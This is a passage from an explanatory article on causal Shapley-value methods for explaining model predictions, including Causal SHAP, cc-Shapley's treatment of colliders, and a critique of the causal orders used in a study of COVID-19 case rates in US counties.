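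In a simulation, smoking and stress both increased coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, while coffee had no effect on cancer. For one prediction, a common version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. On medical data, where the true causal diagram was unknown, the researchers added features in order of importance and measured how quickly predictions improved. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the next best method 0.8589, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Predictive features also raise the score on this test, so even a clear lead would not have shown that the diagram was correct.

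The method leaves the main difficulty unsolved. S, M and Y are all connected in the running example, so no pattern of independence reveals which way the arrows point. The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects the data, which rules out unmeasured traits like perseverance.

Even with the right diagram, the extra weighting makes the result hard to interpret, because background's score is not its direct effect, its total effect or its causal Shapley value. The weighting multiplies the woman's causal Shapley values by the relative sizes of the total effects, 0.4 and 0.6, and rescales the products so that they add up to −0.40. Background gets −0.21 and schooling gets −0.19.

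### Features that the outcome affects

A different problem arises when a model includes consequences of the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast explains the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective. Blood glucose is a collider here, as schooling was in the example with perseverance.

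Their remedy, a new method called cc-Shapley, observes the feature of interest but intervenes on the others. Setting the glucose value by intervention breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets no credit. In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but conditional Shapley values made it look protective in a model that included two measures of blood sugar. cc-Shapley corrected the sign.

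The same could happen to background in a model of income that includes savings. If rich parents give their children money, then among adults with equal savings, those from richer families may have earned less of that money themselves. A richer background could then appear to lower income. The simplest fix is to leave savings out of the model.

Martin and Haufe's method requires a known causal diagram without hidden confounders. It also requires fitting two models for each feature and each set of other features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Their method explains the relation between the features and the outcome, whereas causal Shapley values explain a given fitted model.

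### COVID-19 in US counties

Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19*, used causal Shapley values to make claims about the world. They trained boosted trees to predict confirmed case rates in US counties from thirteen measures, including income, poverty, unemployment, population density and the share of residents who were not white. They analysed the East Coast, the West Coast and the South separately, over two periods between February 2020 and January 2021.

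The paper's main text describes three causal orders.

| Order | Comes first | Then | Comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-white share | Senior citizens and employment, then income and manual work, then poverty and insurance | Density, commuting, transit |
| 2 | Employment, income, manual work | Senior citizens, then non-white share, then poverty and insurance | Density, commuting, transit |
| 3 | Senior citizens | Non-white share, then employment, income and manual work, then poverty and insurance | Density, commuting, transit |

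On the East Coast in the first period, the non-white share ranked first under all three orders, followed by density and average commuting time. In the West, the share of people employed was in the top three under the first two orders but lost importance under the third.

Banerjee and colleagues call the choice of order "quite subjective", so they also tried 20 random arrangements of the five groups in the first order. The scores of the top three measures changed little, while those of the others varied widely. They take this as evidence that their main conclusions are robust.

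The test shows that the top three measures' ranks don't depend on one particular order. But if a measure's score hardly changes when it moves from the beginning of the order to the end, the causal order contributes little to that score. The order matters most for measures that act through others, as poverty and income probably do. Those may be among the measures whose scores varied, which would make the results least reliable for distal causes.

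All 20 arrangements also use the same thirteen measures in the same five groups, so comparing them doesn't test whether something outside the list, such as crowded housing or access to testing, affected both a county's population and its case rate. If something did, all 20 arrangements could be wrong in a similar way.

Some of the reasons for the arrows are weak as well. The second and third orders put the share of senior citizens before the non-white share because older Americans are less likely to be non-white. That explains a correlation between the two shares, but doesn't show that one causes the other. All three orders treat density as a result of poverty and employment, although density also affects which jobs exist in a place and who moves there. If density comes earlier, it may confound the effect of the non-white share. The researchers also fitted regressions with four of the measures,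 but these rely on the same county data and can't show which order is correct.

The study gives good evidence that a county's racial composition helped predict its early case rates, even in a model that included income and density. Its claim that composition drove those rates depends on a diagram that other researchers could reasonably reject.

### From the prediction to the outcome

Causal and asymmetric Shapley values divide up a model's prediction. They describe the outcome only if the model has learned the right relation and the diagram is correct. The table shows the asymmetric causal values that the woman's background would receive under several errors from earlier sections. The true total effect of her background is −0.40 in every case.

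| Situation | Model | Credit to S |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 0.1S + 0.6M | −0.40 |
| Lasso penalty removes S from the model | 0.5M | −0.25 |
| Unmeasured inherited traits affect S and Y | 0.18S + 0.6M | −0.48 |
| Unmeasured perseverance affects M and Y | 0.02S + 0.76M | −0.40 |
| Analyst puts schooling before background | 0.1S + 0.6M | −0.075 |

The lasso's −0.25 correctly describes the model, but the model understates the effect of background. The −0.48 includes confounding, which no choice of order can remove unless the analyst also measures the inherited traits. With perseverance missing, the total is still right because perseverance is unrelated to background, but the method would split it wrongly, into a direct part of −0.02 and an indirect part of −0.38 instead of −0.10 and −0.30.

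An analyst can catch some of these errors by fitting a separate model that includes background and its known confounders but no mediators. In the lasso case, an unpenalised regression of this kind would give −0.40 and reveal the shortfall. When inherited traits are missing, it would give −0.48, the same wrong estimate as before, so agreement between the two methods is not evidence against confounding.
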